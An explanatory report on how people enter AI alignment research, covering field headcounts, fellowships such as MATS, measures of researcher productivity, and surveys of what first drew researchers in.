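# Which recruitment routes have produced productive alignment researchers

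## By what routes do people become alignment researchers?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and, in many sources, law and policy. Some alignment researchers look for ways to train models to do what people want and to keep doing it as models grow more capable. Others work on interpretability, studying the inside of existing models to find out why they act as they do. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists safety teams at Google DeepMind that work on interpretability, "amplified oversight" (helping people judge AI work that they could not check unaided), "control" (limiting the harm a model could do if it worked against its operators) and automating alignment research.

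There is no standard degree or licence for alignment research. People enter the field through books, blogs, reading groups, courses, part-time projects, fellowships, doctorates and software industry jobs. Most researchers have used several of these routes, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them contributed.

### Employers and numbers

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the most recent dated headcount, from September 2025. It estimates that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one) in technical AI safety and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

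McAleese built the technical figure from staff estimates for 70 organisations. The largest estimate is 50, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do, has 31. University groups total roughly 125, none with more than 20, and most of the rest are nonprofits and start-ups with ten people or fewer.

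The list covers people at organisations that McAleese could identify as doing AI safety work. An academic objected in the comments that many university researchers do such work without the label, and McAleese agreed that his figure is a proxy for the size of the field. The list also overcounts by including one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice, with 10 staff and again with 40. "Technical AI safety" here includes security and work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), so an unknown fraction of the 600 are alignment researchers in the strict sense.

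A course provider's figures suggest that the total is too low. BlueDot Impact has run online AI safety courses since 2021, and according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, nearly 1,000 of the people it has reached now hold full-time AI safety roles. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice and came out of effective altruism, or EA, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most.) If the field had only 1,100 people, they would make up about nine-tenths of it, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger, or BlueDot defines an AI safety role more broadly.

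80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from early 2026, also treats 1,100 as a likely undercount and suggests "a few thousand", but gives no list to support that number. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. Her estimate is based on staffing at the AI companies, so it need not conflict with the 80,000 Hours figure. The best available estimate for technical work across all employers is 600 people in late 2025, which is probably too low.

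### The steps, and where each route fits

Most people who enter the field take four steps, though not always in this order.

| Step | Routes that serve it |
|---|---|
| Hearing of the problem | Books, blogs, podcasts, student groups |
| Learning the basics | Reading groups, courses, bootcamps, private study, a first degree |
| A first supervised project | Part-time projects, fellowships, internships, doctorates |
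| A paid post | Jobs at labs, nonprofits, universities and government bodies; grants to individuals; moves from industry |

The basics of alignment research are mostly ordinary university material. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a careers guide that draws on conversations with eleven researchers, calls for linear algebra, probability, calculus, programming and at least one course in machine learning. Aspiring researchers also need to learn the arguments about how advanced AI might go wrong, which reading groups and BlueDot's courses teach. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, concentrates on the engineering.

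Newcomers need the third step because research judgement is hard to learn alone. Researchers call the ability to tell whether a question is worth pursuing "research taste", and people often learn it from a mentor. Part-time programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp offer a supervised project alongside a job or a degree. Fellowships offer full-time supervised projects, with pay, for some weeks or months. MATS, the largest, provides 12 weeks with a mentor in Berkeley or London, a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week for computing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of programmes. A doctorate provides a similar apprenticeship over several years and can also serve as the paid post.

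Moves from industry fit the scheme least well. A machine-learning engineer may already have the technical basics and go straight from hearing of the problem to a job at a lab. But many people from industry go back a step or two. William Saunders could be counted as a recruit from industry, but after a year and a half at Google he joined a summer fellowship, interned at Oxford, began a doctorate and dropped it, and worked at a small research organisation before he joined OpenAI's alignment team.

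The last step, getting hired, is the most selective. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers' "hyper-selective" hiring keeps promising candidates out of the field. Pranjal Garg gives an applicant's view from December 2026 in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. After some success with short research jobs outside AI safety, Garg had spent several months reading mentors' pages and applying within the field, and was mostly rejected.

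### The order in which the routes appeared

The routes developed in roughly the order of the steps, with reading first and large-scale paid training last. Around 2003 an interested student could follow SL4, a mailing list on the far future of technology and the risks of AI. LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that many later researchers read, started around 2008. There were few places to work, and only two organisations on McAleese's technical list date from before 2010. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford began in 2005. The Singularity Institute ran a fellows programme, and at least one SL4 reader gave up a doctorate after joining it.

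In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for concern about advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence*. University groups followed, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. In 2017, still only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to the estimate 80,000 Hours uses. By 2018, newcomers could apply for an internship at CHAI or for MIRI's summer fellowship.

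McAleese's figures show that the field grew slowly for a decade and has grown rapidly since about 2020. He fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical headcount. Several of the institutions that now matter most to newcomers were founded in 2021, including Anthropic, BlueDot and MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation, which hosts researchers in Berkeley, estimated that programmes would train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than three times McAleese's count of all technical posts. Some fellows attend two or three programmes, which may inflate the number, and others return to a degree afterwards. The field has also grown since September 2025, but at 21% a year it would have added only about 160 technical posts by the end of 2026. Unless McAleese's count is badly wrong, a large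 share of these fellows cannot be moving straight into posts at the organisations it covers.

Getting into a programme is still hard. cleverhack relays estimates from May 2026 that selective full-time programmes accept 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20%. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which drew more than 2,000 applications, accepts about 1.6%. Some of the newest programmes are for people who already have a track record. MATS now runs a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own agenda, paying $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and Anthropic has one for established technical leaders.

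### One career, several claims

Alex Turner, one of the eleven researchers in *How to become an AI safety researcher*, used at least four of these routes in about two years. In 2016, at college, he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, online fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In 2017, while working on a doctorate in artificial intelligence on a topic unrelated to safety, he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which convinced him that the problem was serious and that he should find out whether he was suited to working on it. He then taught himself a good deal of mathematics from a MIRI reading guide and sought out people who already worked on safety. In 2018 CHAI accepted him as an intern. He also switched his doctoral research to safety, which meant changing supervisors.

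Bostrom's book has a strong claim to the credit for Turner becoming an alignment researcher, since he names it as what convinced him. But his thesis was still on the wrong topic. He used MIRI's guide to decide what to study next, and CHAI then gave him a place to do alignment work. His university may not have funded any of this with alignment in mind, but it had already admitted him to a doctorate in AI and it let him change course. Even Turner probably doesn't know whether he would have picked up Bostrom's book without the fan fiction.

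If each of the five published a tally of the researchers it had helped to produce, all five could include Turner in good faith, and anyone who added up the tallies would count Turner five times.

The usual remedy is to ask about a programme's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is the right question to ask about a single programme, but the impacts of several programmes needn't sum to the number of researchers they produced. If Turner needed both the book and the internship, the field would have lost him without either one, so each has an impact of one researcher and the total is two. If either would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each has an impact of zero and the total is zero, although together they produced a researcher.

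The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit so that the shares sum to one. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could have arrived. In both of the cases above, the book and the internship are each credited with half a researcher. A funder deciding whether to close the internship needs to know which case holds, and can't tell from these shares because they are the same in both.

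Timing also makes the question harder. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says the programme puts acceleration ahead of conversion because producing a researcher takes a long time, often requires an apprenticeship and has a high drop-out rate. If a fellow would have reached the same job two years later without MATS, the programme added two years of research, but someone counting alumni in the field would credit it with the whole career.

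80,000 Hours calculates that BlueDot accounts for "nearly 100" careers in AI safety if its courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in AI safety roles about 10% more likely to enter the field. Under that assumption, about 909 of every 1,000 would have entered without the courses, which leaves about 91 who entered because of them. The 10% is an assumption that 80,000 Hours offers as a cautious one, and the result depends heavily on it. The same calculation gives ten careers at 1% and 333 at 50%.

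Measuring a programme's effect, rather than assuming it, requires accounting for selection effects, which are differences in results that come from who was chosen or who answered rather than from what the programme did. Turner had already taught himself the mathematics and met people in the field when CHAI accepted him, so a comparison between CHAI's interns and ordinary doctoral students would have favoured CHAI even if he had learned nothing there. Selection also affects career stories. *How to become an AI safety researcher* warns that its interviewees are not a random sample and that survivorship bias may affect what they report. They would not include someone who read the same books as Turner, worked through the same guide and then gave up.

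Surveys of former participants probably overstate how many work in the field, because people who found a job there have more reason to reply than those who drifted away. Suppose a training programme has 100 alumni, of whom 40 work in AI safety. If 30 of those 40 reply, but only 15 of the other 60 do, two-thirds of respondents will work in the field, compared with 40% of all alumni. Readers can partly judge the risk of this bias from the response rate, which is 45% in this example.

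## How is a researcher's productivity measured?

Programmes and funders mostly judge alignment researchers by their papers, citations, acceptances at top conferences, jobs in the field, mentors' ratings and the organisations they have founded. In late 2026 MATS advertised the share of its alumni working in the field, more than 215 publications in four years, more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 publications with at least 59 citations each). Funders want to know how far someone's work has helped to make AI systems do what people intend, but that is harder to observe than any of these measures.

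Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found none that had specified its outcome measures before a cohort ran. This leaves programmes free to report whichever measures came out well.

### Papers, citations and conferences

A count of papers shows whether someone finishes research and makes it public. But people use "publication" loosely. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of alumni reported publishing alignment work during or since the programme, and the most common kind was a LessWrong post (45%). Counting such posts can give a weekend's write-up the same weight as a year's experiments, but excluding them misses work the field reads.

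A paper's findings may also be unconfirmed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot check of ten alignment papers, none of which had independent verification. The sample was small and only one person coded it, so this is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Shared authorship inflates the totals, since three co-authors can each list the same paper. To avoid this, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) split each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. This shrank the sample by about two-fifths.

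Citations measure how much other people use, or at least mention, a piece of work. Ranking by citations can reverse a ranking by number of papers. Between January 2020 and March 2025, six leading American universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI, by the adjusted count of Strauss and colleagues, and five companies produced 1,527, but the companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities, although only Google DeepMind published more papers than all of them. Someone comparing doctorates with moves to industry could therefore favour either route, depending on whether they counted papers or citations.

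The citation gap between company and university papers remained after adjusting for topic. A company paper had roughly a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 1–2% or less for a university paper. Companies may do better work, have more computing power or get more attention, and citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Databases also have large gaps. OpenAlex, the open database that supplied most of this study's records, contains no Anthropic papers, so the researchers collected those from the company's website. They still appear to have missed an OpenAI paper on training from human feedback, which has 13,000 citations and would have raised OpenAI's citation total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

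Counting only papers accepted at conferences adds a check by reviewers and is a much stricter test than counting all publications. An analysis of MATS's selection tabulates an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Of the 20 respondents from cohort 7.1, 75% had published something, but only 30% had a paper at a top conference. The test excludes theorists who post their results on a forum and lab employees whose work stays internal. The number of lab employees in this position may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

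### Why raw publication rates cannot rank cohorts

The most detailed publication counts for a fellowship come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website dated 10 May 2026. It draws on applications, mentor evaluations and a tracker of alumni publications, so whoever wrote it probably had access to MATS's internal records. MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly. The site's commentary sometimes contradicts its tables. On the alumni survey page, for instance, the commentary ranks skill gains below connections and a stronger résumé as benefits of MATS, but the table ranks skill gains first. The tables deserve more trust than the commentary, but both deserve less than a signed report.

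The site's page on *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the number of fellows in each cohort who published at least once after the programme. The percentages and combined totals below are calculated from those counts.

| Round | Cohort .0 | Cohort .1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
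| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | none listed | 12 of 87 (14%) |

MATS cohort 6.1 has a publication rate of 94% and cohort 9.0 a rate of 14%. This gap doesn't show that MATS got worse, because fellows from round 6 had about two years to publish, while those from cohort 9.0 had only about six months.

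The two cohorts also contain different kinds of people. The site lists each fellow under the latest cohort they attended, and the ".1" labels appear to mark MATS's extension, a further period of funded research. Entry to the extension is selective. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for that extension after considering mentors' endorsements, independent funding and the quality of research plans. Cohort 6.1 is therefore probably made up of people who had already done well and then had more time to write up their work, while cohort 9.0 still includes everyone from its round. It is fairer to compare cohort 9.0 with the whole of round 6, at 76%.

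Time alone could explain much of the remaining gap. If 14% of fellows in every round published within six months, about 60% within a year and about 75% within two years, the combined figures for rounds 6 to 9 would look much as they do now. Round 5 has a lower publication rate despite having had the most time, but it had only 51 fellows, so the difference could be chance. The alumni survey also fits this explanation. In late 2025, 33% of the 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 reported a publication, and the later tracker shows publications for 63% of all 75 fellows in that cohort. The two sources cover different people and may count publications differently, so they only roughly indicate how quickly the rate rises.

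The same problem affects comparisons between programmes, since one that began in 2021 will have alumni who have had longer to publish than those of one that began in 2025. A fair comparison would use the same interval for every fellow, for example by counting those who published within 18 months of starting. It would also follow everyone admitted, including those who did not go on to an extension.

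Citations take even longer to appear, and they keep accumulating after a researcher has stopped work. In June 2026, a MATS advertisement on DMANET (2026), a mathematics mailing list, reported more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations. By late 2026, MATS had more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. Citations had grown by nearly 40% and publications by less than 10%, so most of the new citations probably went to papers already published by June.

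### Jobs, organisations founded and mentors' ratings

A job in AI safety shows that an employer thought someone worth paying, and it usually comes sooner than a citation record. But it shows little about what the person then produces, and programmes define the outcome differently. BlueDot, for example, reports the share of graduates who reach "impactful roles", but Thomas-Walters points out that BlueDot doesn't define the term.

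Paper counts miss the jobs and research agendas that a founder can create for other people. Counting organisations founded captures some of this, but the usual statistic is crude. According to DMANET's MATS advertisement, 10% of pre-2025 alumni had co-founded an active AI safety start-up. Three co-founders of the same start-up each count towards that figure, and a co-founder of a start-up with two staff counts the same as a co-founder of one with fifty.

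Mentors watch fellows work for weeks, so they can notice skill that has not yet led to a paper. MATS mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". The selection site's page *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines these ratings with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of ratings that accounts for the most variation between fellows. It would account for about 25% of the variance if the four ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. Across four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each, it accounted for 60% to 69%, with nearly equal weight on each rating. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

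A mentor who thinks a fellow carries out research well usually also rates the fellow highly for knowledge and commitment. The site's commentary calls this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences each separate judgement. But the same pattern would appear if the best fellows really were better at everything. Separating the two explanations would require raters to judge each quality without knowing the others. Either way, the four scores provide much less information than four independent scores would. They still provide more than a single score, since a second component accounts for another 21% to 23% (the commentary puts it at only 10–15%).

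Mentors' ratings are no better than paper counts for ranking cohorts. The average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts, according to the site's overview. Perhaps the fellows were equally good each time, or perhaps mentors rate each fellow relative to the others they have just met.

The measures also correlate only weakly with each other. At MATS, reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. The selection site's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. Their correlations with later publication were all between −0.04 and 0.08. With 72 to 100 fellows in each comparison, none of these is clearly different from zero. The reviewers may be judging something real that the mentors overlook, or their scores may be mostly noise.

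Early judgements of individuals can be wrong. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* is a first-hand account by a researcher whom OpenAI twice rejected for an internship without an interview, and whose first paper received poor reviews. The researcher later did research at CHAI and at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

### A few people may account for most of the value

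An average is of little use to a funder if most of a programme's value comes from a handful of people. A MATS staff member, commenting on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars were responsible for most of the impact. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, had the impression that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieved more than the other 12 combined. The commenter called this estimate rough and circumstantial.

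Productivity is probably very uneven among researchers, because one researcher may open a line of work that dozens of others follow, or found the organisation that employs them. The OpenAI paper has 13,000 citations, about three-quarters as many as all of MATS's publications combined.

Suppose one researcher in 60 achieves as much as 59 ordinary ones. A cohort of 60 with one such person has an average almost twice that of a cohort with none. If each place in a programme has a 1 in 60 chance of going to such a person, about 36% of its cohorts will have none. A funder comparing two cohorts could easily conclude that one programme was twice as good when both were equally good at choosing and training people. The median would be the same in both cohorts, but it would not reflect the exceptional researcher's work.

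Bibliometric studies support part of this picture. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. Only 4,564 of the 20,690 authors, or 22%, had two or more papers in the collection, though some of the others will have published elsewhere, because the collection leaves out journals and preprints. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. That figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so it mostly reflects how concentrated co-authorship is in general. Neither this study nor the one by Strauss and colleagues measures how citations divide among individual alignment researchers, so the claim about value still rests mainly on the impressions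 of people who run programmes.

Some evaluators try to give more weight to more capable researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates benefits in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". A reader of the published model files found that every ability setting was one and asked where a supposed tenfold difference came from. An evaluator would need reliable judgements of ability to choose these weights well, and mentors' ratings have not yet been shown to provide them.

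### Researchers disagree about which work helps

Even a perfect count of papers would not measure progress, because researchers disagree about which papers did any good. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. RLHF began partly as alignment research, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Its critics think it sped up the development of dangerous AI by making chatbots commercially attractive.

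In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of the method by someone who had worked on it, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. The post's author replied that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well. When the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, the author accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5%, but estimated that holding it back would have delayed advanced AI by only one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money sped up advanced AI several times more than ordinary AI investment did, and also worried about a race between companies.

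So they partly agreed about the money but still disagreed about the harm. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers' work on it had achieved nothing. The author answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. Citation counts can't settle these disagreements. The OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations is about RLHF, and a critic of the method might think the paper did a lot of harm.

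The dispute now extends well beyond one technique. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the field no longer shares any definition of "alignment research" under which such research is reliably good for the world. The number of papers counted also depends on which topics are included. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 2,874 papers matched only safety keywords and 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, so someone who regards work on bias and fairness as alignment will find about twice as many papers as someone who does not.

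The reply is that imperfect observable measures are better than none. In a response to Thomas-Walters, Kidd said that simple counts of job placements, papers, citations and organisations founded were useful, but warned that short-term measures could badly mislead because nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of human extinction. He also noted that MATS's most important results typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters would track whether applicants were working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and use publication as a second measure, because an outsider can check both without a survey.

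Counting researchers and papers seems reasonable for finding out whether a route produces working researchers at all. If hardly any of a programme's alumni are doing research two years later, it has failed at that, whatever one thinks of RLHF. Counts are much less suitable for ranking routes that all produce researchers, because the route that produced the most papers may have produced the least useful ones. Programmes could help by breaking their counts down by research area, so that a funder who thinks RLHF did harm could leave out papers on it.

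## What first drew researchers in, and how much was due to books?

Fellowship staff can look up what their alumni went on to publish, but nobody has a list of everyone who read a particular book or blog, so the evidence on reading comes mostly from asking people already in the field what influenced them. They give writing roughly 15–30% of the credit, depending on the question, and organisations at least twice as much. Many researchers describe reading as an early influence, often years before they decided to work on AI safety. A few studies that exposed people to arguments about AI safety found mixed effects on their beliefs and smaller effects on what they do at work.

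### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The most detailed data come from a late-2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving. The respondents did, or were interested in, "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future, often by reducing the risk of global catastrophes. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted them by the work they seemed likely to pursue. The categories included technical AI work, AI policy, other work on AI, research on global priorities, and "meta" work such as building the EA community, and a large group was undecided. The results on influences pool all respondents, so they only partly describe alignment researchers.

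Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each field to suggest people whose careers looked unusually valuable and who had come to their attention since mid-2017. It then invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) answered a questionnaire that probably took three hours, in return for $200 for themselves or a charity. So few people declined that non-response bias must be small. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem, because the funder and its advisers mostly picked people they knew, and some advisers worked at organisations covered by the survey.

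The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since they became teenagers that they expected to help them do more good than people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then chose the four factors that mattered most. This produced 867 listings, ranging from a single conversation to a supportive family. Open Philanthropy found that about 38% of the listings named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or meeting place. Another 11% were clearly related to EA but named nothing so specific. Most of the rest had no evident connection with the movement.

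Respondents then saw a list of 34 organisations, works and meeting places connected with EA, and rated how each had affected them. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 impact point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative values for hindering. Each person could give the top rating only three times. If someone ticked two boxes for one influence, Open Philanthropy averaged the two scores, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together came to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. An influence's share was its net points divided by the total net points for all influences.

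Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version of each figure, which counted answers more heavily if they came from people with more promising careers. A group of advisers guessed the altruistic value of each respondent's career, on a scale where two people with a weight of 20 count for as much as one with a weight of 40. An answer of "helped a lot" from someone with a weight of 20 added 200 points. Most weights were below 100, and a few were much higher. The weighting allows for the possibility that a few people account for most of a field's value, but it relies on the same kind of early judgement that has proved unreliable elsewhere. Open Philanthropy stressed how uncertain the guesses were, and noted that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights.

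The weights changed the overall results little. The main exception was OpenAI, which did much better in the weighted figures because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Its higher score probably reflects where influential people worked in 2020 more than what drew them in.

The table shows how respondents divided the credit. The first column covers the 34 listed influences, measured in several ways. The second covers only the 38% of open-ended listings that named something specific.

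| | Share among the 34 influences | Share of specific items in the open question |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Books, blog posts and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups, forums and other meeting places | 10–20% | about 10% |
| Conversations with particular people | not on the list | about 30% |

Writing looks less important as the question becomes broader. Only about 50 of the 867 listings (15% of 38%, or about 6%) named a piece of writing. But the categories undercount reading. 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation, although every respondent who first met EA ideas through it did so on its website. Online forums count as meeting places, although people mostly go there to read.

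No influence got more than 10% of the impact points, compared with about 3% each if all 34 had scored equally. The best performers got about 40 times as many points as the worst. Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as important as the others, but after seeing the results it moved towards thinking the differences were smaller. The rating scale may have narrowed the differences, since the top rating is worth only ten times the lowest positive one. A respondent who owed a whole career to one book could give it no more than 10 points.

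Three of the seven influences that did well on most measures were the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. The other four were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, and local and university EA groups. Rose concluded that some individuals' writing had as much influence on these respondents as whole organisations did. This is the survey's best evidence that books were important. Books also keep reaching new readers at little cost after their authors have moved on, and the rankings don't adjust for cost.

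The rankings depend a good deal on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% named an organisation, work or meeting place among their top factors, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th on those that did not. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, because it was running the survey and respondents may have been crediting it for grants to others on the list. The other rankings can't be free of this problem either, because people who see a familiar name and are asked whether it helped them may instead say whether they like it.

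### How people first heard of the ideas

Most respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first heard of these ideas at about university age. Their median age was 20, and 27% were 18 or younger. About a quarter were introduced by personal contacts, the most common route. Other routes included the 80,000 Hours website, LessWrong, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR, the Yudkowsky fan fiction that Alex Turner read at college), university philosophy classes and the popular blog *Wait But Why*. The survey's designers had left *Wait But Why* off their list of 34 influences, but more people came through it than they had expected.

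Rose had to judge whether to credit a book or the friend who mentioned it. If a friend mentioned HPMOR in passing and the respondent then read all of it and moved on to LessWrong, he counted the book as the introduction, but he counted the friend if the friend had been more central to the experience. Another person played some part in 36% of first encounters, about ten percentage points more than the share he attributed to personal contact. So for around one respondent in ten, a different coder might have credited another person instead of what the respondent read, watched or attended.

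The mix of sources can change within a few years. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much larger survey of people in the movement, personal contacts introduced 17.1% of those who got involved in 2020, 80,000 Hours 16.5% and podcasts 15.2%. Podcasts had introduced only 3% of those who got involved before 2017. Sam Harris's podcast was named by 59% of the people who named one, so he may have introduced about 9% of the 2020 newcomers. Harris interviewed the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, that year. The survey shows only what brought people to EA, and few of these newcomers will have become alignment researchers.

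*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a technology company. The questions were mainly about personality, moral values and views on research, so the answers show who was in the field but give little information about how they got there. AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Recruiting this way would exaggerate the importance of forums even in a survey that asked how people entered the field, because people who never read the forums would not see the invitation.

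### What people named in 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. Its 329 respondents included staff at AI labs and at technical and policy organisations, along with people early in their careers. They again named their top four influences without seeing a list. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues that more people should work on bringing others into the field.

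| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
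| *Cold Takes*, a blog | 5 | 2% |

The six authors and *Cold Takes* got 106 mentions in total, so at most 32% of respondents put any of them in their top four. University groups alone were in the top four for 25%. Yudkowsky's writing got many more mentions than any other author's, and the category presumably includes his fiction as well as his essays.

Bostrom's writing was among the most robust influences in 2020, but only one respondent in 27 named it in 2023. The two surveys covered different people and used different measures, so this doesn't prove that his influence fell, though the result would make sense if newcomers were reading other things by then. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the 2023 answers mainly reflect people's experiences between 2020 and 2022.

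The grantmaker warns of further biases, since some respondents came through organisations that recruit people into the field, and all knew that a funder of such organisations was asking. Sixty percent named something that the funder's own team supported. According to the same post, more people have come to AI safety since 2023 without going through EA first, so older results on MacAskill or Singer may be a poor guide to how alignment researchers enter now.

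### Where reading comes in a career

Unlike a list of top influences, life stories can show the order in which things happened. Ten of the eleven career sketches in *How to become an AI safety researcher* mention reading, though not always about AI. Three of the researchers said *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing.

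Scott Emmons had wanted to do academic research since high school and had already done some in network science. An ethics course in his first year at university led him to Singer's *Practical Ethics* and an interest in utilitarianism. He said *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours then turned his general interest in research into an interest in AI safety, and he began a doctorate at Berkeley. He would probably have become a researcher without either of them, but the reading seems to have changed his subject. The same seems true of Turner and of another of the eleven, who moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading Bostrom.

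Ondrej Bajgar came to safety research more slowly. While studying mathematics, he read the *Wait But Why* article on AI, became convinced that the technology would matter enormously, and taught himself machine learning, but he didn't yet study safety. He took a job at IBM Watson working on text understanding, and grew worried when he saw how little attention people at the big AI conferences paid to long-term effects. He then joined a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, and two years later he began a doctorate at Oxford. His reading brought him into AI, but on its own it might have led him only to work on making AI more capable.

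Ramana Kumar started reading LessWrong when the forum was new, and first learned about AI alignment from Yudkowsky's essays there. His doctorate was on the formal verification of software. He later applied to a MIRI workshop, and the contacts he made there led to research collaborations, a grant and eventually a job on DeepMind's safety team.

The grantmaker's post adds more recent stories. Neel Nanda, who now does interpretability research at Google DeepMind, read HPMOR at 14 and found LessWrong and EA through it. At university he still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". He later went to a summer camp, got involved with the EA group at Cambridge and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. He nearly accepted a full-time job at a trading firm before choosing a year of safety internships instead. Ryan Kidd of MATS also read HPMOR and LessWrong at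 school. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he didn't expect human-level AI any time soon until he came across the idea again through EA in about 2020. His interest shifted towards AI risk after he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival.

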